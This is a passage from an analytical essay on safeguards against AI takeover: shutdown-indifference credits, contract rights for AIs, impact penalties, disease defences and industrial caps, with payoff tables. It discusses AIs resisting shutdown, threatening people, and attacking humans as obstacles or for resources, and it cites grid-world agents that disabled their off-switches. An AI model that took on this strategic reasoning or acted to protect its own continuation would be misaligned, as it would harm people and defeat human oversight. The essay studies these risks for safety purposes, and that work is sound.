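Modest goals also work as a safeguard only if all powerful AIs have them. Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if only some of the AIs in power want rapid industrial growth, it will happen anyway unless the others fight them or they all reach an agreement. He also thinks a lack of interest in growth wouldn't change the death toll much, because the AIs' other activities might kill people as a side effect. That seems too pessimistic about AIs with only small goals, since a few projects do less damage than a planet-wide industry. But developers have little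 reason to prefer an AI that stops once it has met its goal.

### Getting rich without stealing

People would also be safer if AIs gained more from buying land than from taking it. An AI that worked better and faster than people could sell its labour and become richer than any of them. It would then have little to gain from robbing them, and if it helped to weaken property rights, other AIs could more easily rob it of its own wealth.

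Human societies offer some support for this argument. Most people over eighty no longer work, and younger people could easily overpower them, yet rich countries don't confiscate their savings. A government that tried would alarm people in their seventies, who would be next. An AI might have the same worry, because newer models would eventually overtake it. If that led it to respect property, people could live on investments and pensions after their work had lost its value. If they owned only 0.01% of an economy a million times the size of today's, they would still be a hundred times richer than they are now.

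But AIs could easily protect one another's property without protecting people's. Colonial governments often seized land from the people who already lived on it while enforcing strict property law among the settlers, and the settlers didn't conclude that they would be next. An AI also might not get rich by honest work, since people could train competitors to do the same job for less.

Even an honest AI could leave people to starve. A hectare of wheat yields about three and a half tonnes a year, worth perhaps $800. A hectare of solar panels generates roughly a gigawatt-hour, worth perhaps $40,000 before the cost of the panels. If AIs wanted unlimited electricity, most farmers would earn more by selling or leasing their land, and people with neither land nor savings would go hungry. An AI could also change the climate, or block sunlight with collectors in space, without breaking any property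 rule, because nobody owns either.

### An AI with no stake in its off-switch

An AI has a reason to resist shutdown only if it loses something by being shut down, and engineers could try to remove that loss. Say the theorem-proving AI expects to prove 1,000 theorems if it keeps running and only one if somebody switches it off today. If its designers credit it with 999 extra theorems whenever somebody uses the switch, both outcomes score 1,000. The AI then gains nothing by hiding the switch or threatening the person next to it.

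The credit has to be exactly right. With a credit of 900, the AI would still score 99 more by staying on. With a credit of 1,100, it would score 101 more by being switched off, so it might frighten somebody into using the switch. The designers would also have to adjust the credit whenever the AI's prospects changed.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) similarly say in *Conservative Agency* that an agent should have an incentive to accept shutdown but none to shut itself down. They cite *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

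*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that accepts correction in simulations of several toy universes. It also proves that a stricter version of the agent would accept correction in a broad range of universes, provided they meet a condition about preserving its reward function. This version always chooses an action with the highest possible score and, if several are tied, picks one that leaves its reward function unchanged. The proof is good evidence that corrigibility is a coherent idea, but it doesn't show how to train corrigibility into a neural network, whose goals nobody writes down in advance.

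Even a perfect design of this kind would give the AI a reason to stop people from building rivals. If people build a second AI that takes half of the first one's computers, the first proves 500 theorems instead of 1,000. The first AI gets no credit for this loss because nobody has used the switch, so it would give up anything worth less than 500 theorems to prevent it. Designers could add a credit for losing computers to a rival, but then the AI wouldn't protect its computers from thieves either.

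A working off-switch also gives some protection against the resource and collateral routes, because people can use it when they see solar panels spreading or the planet warming. They would have to act early, since energy use that doubles at a steady rate causes little warming until the last few doublings.

### A reason to keep trading

People and AIs might also avoid fighting if both gained more from trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although their goals often conflict with those of others.

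Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it at will. The company usually wants to if a replacement would serve its purposes better. Salib and Goldstein count deleting or retraining an AI as an attack by people. They define an attack by AIs as anything that permanently prevents people from pursuing their own goals. The table gives their invented payoffs, with the AIs' payoffs first.

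| Who attacks | Payoffs without contracts (AIs, people) | Payoffs with contracts (AIs, people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Only the AIs | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Only the people | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Neither | 3,000, 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without contracts, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking is worth 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back is worth 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if they held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help much, because they already expect people to shut them down.

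Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted or retrained would be fragile. People could still make the AIs work for them all the time. The AIs would accept this only if it was worth more to them than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would insist on it only if it was worth more to them than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. If an unopposed attack yields 5,000, the AIs could have 1,500 and the people 3,500, but if it yields 3,999, there isn't enough to share and both sides go back to attacking.

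Contracts increase the total payoff by letting both sides gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 points to each, slightly more than a successful attack. An attack would end trade, so both sides do better to keep trading. The contracts have to be small enough for a court to enforce. A court can enforce payment for a vaccine, but if an AI broke a promise not to wipe out humanity, no court would be left to enforce it.

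Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual suspicion, because a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking. If lasting trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should hold back only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would itself build trust by showing that people meant to cooperate.

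Both sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace became the better choice. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is always better. The same problem arises if trade has a foreseeable end. Once an AI expects fewer than 1,667 further trades, it gains more by attacking, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack first.

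Trade would end when people had nothing left to sell, but Salib and Goldstein think that could take a long time, even if AIs became better than people at every task. An AI whose time was extremely valuable might still pay people to look after its servers, to free itself for more profitable work. Yudkowsky illustrated this principle with hot dogs, and it has the same weakness here. Salib and Goldstein accept that it fails if AIs run short of something people need to live, such as energy, because keeping the workers alive would then cost more than their work was worth. Contract rights therefore give little protection against the resource route.

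They add that a very powerful AI might solve an energy shortage with fusion reactors. That would relieve the competition for energy, but enough reactors would overheat the planet. Contracts don't prevent this kind of harm either, because two parties can both profit from a deal that injures somebody else. An AI and a coal mine owner could trade for years while the climate got worse for everyone.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is relevant to AIs of roughly human power, the kind their model covers, but it is much weaker for AIs that could do without people.

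AIs that own property could also use it to buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein would let them keep their rights only as long as they didn't use their wealth to become better at harming people. Courts could enforce that condition only while they still had power over the AIs.

### Defences against a deliberate attack

People may be able to make it harder for an AI to kill them even if they can't remove its reasons for doing so. Many extinction scenarios involve an engineered disease, so useful defences include watching for new germs, filtering indoor air, stockpiling masks and developing vaccines quickly. To shrink an outbreak, these measures must prevent more than two-thirds of infections if each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and more than nine-tenths if each would infect ten.

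The AI in *AI 2027* infects almost everyone silently before triggering the disease, so doctors would have no sick patients to alert them. Air filters would still work, because they don't depend on anyone noticing an outbreak. An AI could also release several diseases at once, or send drones to kill the survivors.

An imperfect defence can still change an AI's decision. In one of the earlier examples, the AI's expected loss was 41 units if it killed everyone, 50 if it policed people and 60 if it seized their computers, so it killed them. The 41 units accounted for a 0.1% chance that people would stop it despite the attack. If better defences raised that chance to 3%, the expected loss from killing everyone would rise to 70 units, and the AI would do better to police people.

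Greenblatt notes that measures that don't prevent an eventual AI takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier, failed attempts. Defences against disease look most useful here, because failed attempts would probably come from weaker AIs, which would have fewer weapons to choose from and no robot armies to complete a takeover.

Masks and filters might protect people from some factory smoke, but neither they nor vaccines would protect anyone from a twelve-degree rise in global temperature. A health agency looking for signs of an attack would not find a new power station suspicious.

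### Charging an AI for its side effects

Impact penalties, which reduce an AI's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires, are aimed mainly at the collateral route. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals, so it needs no list of possible side effects. Breaking the machines in a factory, for example, makes it harder to do almost anything there. An AI that is penalized for such changes will tend to leave the machines alone, even if its instructions don't mention them.

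In the version used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an action a in a situation s scores

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task itself, and n is the number of other goals. Qᵢ is how well the AI could do at goal i from then on if it switched to that goal. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula averages the changes over the n other goals and multiplies the result by λ.

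A hypothetical AI runs a chemical works beside a lake. It can dump its waste in the lake for a reward of 10, treat the waste first for a reward of 8, or do nothing for a reward of 0. Its designers also have it measure how well it could achieve two other goals, farming fish and supplying clean water. If it does nothing, it could score 50 for fish and 40 for water. Dumping would reduce these scores to 30 and 35, an average change of 12.5. Treating the waste would leave them at 49 and 40, an average change of 0.5.

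| Weight λ | Score for dumping | Score for treating | Score for doing nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.75 | 7.95 | 0 | Dumps |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 7.75 | 0 | Treats |
| 20 | −240 | −2 | 0 | Nothing |

The AI treats its waste if the weight is between about 0.17 and 16. At lower weights it pollutes, and at higher weights the factory closes.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an AI from collecting power. An AI that bought every computer in the country would become better at nearly everything and would lose points for it. It would usually lose points for disabling its off-switch too, because staying on would let it do much more.

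*Conservative Agency* first tested the penalty in five small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time for up to 20 steps. An ordinary agent got a crate stuck in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that had the penalty and planned several steps ahead did none of these and also passed the other two tests. It used 30 other goals, chosen at random, but as few as five were enough.

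Small changes to the penalty had odd results. One agent's penalty was based on how much the world differed from how it would have been if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. Another agent, which didn't plan ahead, disabled its off-switch. Its penalty was based on a comparison between disabling the switch now and waiting one step. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting, so the two options seemed almost the same. In a simplified calculation by Turner and colleagues, this mistake reduces the measured change from 250 to 1 at the discount rate they used in the tests.

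The harder 2020 tests used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and measured how much the agent disturbed green cells that had nothing to do with its task. With a single other goal, which the computer generated without the designers' help, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's side effects, depending on the task. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two of the four tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

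*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea for present-day AI agents. It replaces the other goals with scores from several weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models. The weight rises after each harmful action and falls after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. This works well for mistakes in software but is less suitable for preventing extinction, since nobody would be left to adjust the weight after the first failure.

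A more basic weakness is that attainable utility preservation measures what the AI can do, not how people fare. If the two other goals at the chemical works had been playing chess and counting pebbles, dumping waste would have changed neither score, and the AI would have polluted the lake however heavily the penalty was weighted. Random goals worked in small grids, where breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. It is much less clear that they would work on a planet full of machines, where an AI could kill everyone and still be able to achieve almost any goal.

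Slow damage is also easy to miss. The 2019 tests discounted the future by 0.4% a step. If a step were a day, losing an ability in ten years would count less than a millionth as much as losing it today, so the AI would almost ignore damage from carbon dioxide. Designers could choose a smaller discount, but the AI would then have to predict the effects of its actions much further ahead.

### Limits on industry

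Governments could limit the damage by capping energy use, taxing pollution and reserving land for farms. An indifferent AI would treat a fine like any other cost. If a filter costs 3 units, the fine for not having one is 5 and inspectors catch 80% of offenders, the AI expects to lose 4 by going without, so it buys the filter. It would go without the filter if inspectors caught fewer than 60%.

A cap on waste heat could still let industry grow a great deal. The earlier figures imply that industry could use 64 times as much energy as today with only 0.8°C of warming from the heat itself, and any further growth could take place in space. Fossil fuels would need a far lower cap because they also release greenhouse gases. Farmland would need separate protection, because a solar-powered industry could cover every field with panels without exceeding the heat cap.

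The cap would have to apply everywhere. If a country with a tenth of the world's energy use ignored it and doubled its own use every year, that country would reach 64 times the world's present total in a little over nine years, compared with six if the whole world grew at that rate. The cap would therefore delay this by about three years. Satellites could easily spot power stations on that scale, so the difficulty would be making the country stop.

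Limits like these could work in a machine economy with no single ruler, such as the one in Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story, as long as people still controlled the government. Nobody could enforce them after a takeover. The limits might also make the obstacle route more dangerous, because an inspector who can close a power station is a threat to any AI that needs the power.

### Measures that cover every route

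An AI that valued people enough wouldn't kill them by any of the three routes, but it would have to value them much more to spare them when they were obstacles than to avoid killing them for resources or as collateral damage.

Salib and Goldstein write that nobody today knows how to reliably make AI systems pursue the goals people want. It would also be hard to tell when somebody had succeeded, because good behaviour by an AI that still depends on people proves little about its goals. Developers would need other evidence, perhaps from examining how the AI makes its decisions.

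The alternative is to wait to build such powerful systems until developers have that evidence. Waiting blocks all three routes for as long as it lasts, and nobody has to guess which is the most dangerous. Salib and Goldstein say that a legal ban on creating dangerous misaligned AIs "might be wise, if feasible", but see political, strategic and practical barriers. They wrote their proposal for a world in which people build such AIs anyway.

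A ban would need nearly perfect compliance. If ten developers could build a dangerous AI, and each had a 1% chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that all ten would comply for ten years would be only 37%. A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile if people used the time to improve the other safeguards.

### The danger of being harmless

People could weaken the obstacle motive by making themselves harmless, for example by handing over their AI chips or giving up the power to switch AIs off. An AI would then have less reason to kill them as a threat, but they would lose the means to stop it from taking their farmland or overheating the planet.

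Whether people should give up their power depends on how much it protects them. Suppose that people who keep it have a 30% chance of dying as obstacles and a 40% chance of dying because of industrial expansion. If these risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. If they give up their power, the first risk falls to 5% but the second rises to 80%, for a total of 81%, so they should keep it. But if they couldn't have stopped the expansion anyway, the second risk would be 80% either way, and keeping their power would raise the total to 86%. With these numbers, people should keep their power only if doing so reduces the risk from industrial expansion from 80% to below about 73%.

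A shutdown design largely avoids this dilemma because people keep the off switch but the AI no longer has a reason to fear it. Trade also avoids some of the dilemma by making people more useful alive. Threats make the dilemma worse. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that people could build a system that would destroy resources AIs value if the AIs took over. That would make a takeover less rewarding, but it would also give an AI a strong reason to get rid of the people who ran the system.

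The table assumes that each safeguard works as its designers intend.

| Safeguard | Resource route | Obstacle route | Collateral route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals an AI can finish | Works if the AI stops when the job is done | Works only after the job is done | Reduces the harm, because the AI needs less industry |
| Property norms | Protect owners, but not people without land or savings | Give AIs a lawful way to gain power | Don't protect the climate |
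| No stake in shutdown | Helps if people use the switch in time | Removes the fear of shutdown, but not of rivals | Helps if people use the switch in time |
| Contract rights for AIs | Fail if AIs run short of what people need | Work while trade is worth more than attacking | No help, and faster growth could add to the harm |
| Defences against disease | No help | Make killing harder and failed attacks less deadly | No help against heat |
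| Impact penalties | Discourage large seizures | Discourage disabling the off-switch | Work if the measured goals depend on what people need |
| Limits on industry | Work for land that governments can protect | May give AIs another reason to attack | Work while people can enforce them |
| AI that values people | Slight concern may be enough | Needs strong concern | Slight concern may be enough |
| Not building such AI | Works while everyone complies | Works while everyone complies | Works while everyone complies |
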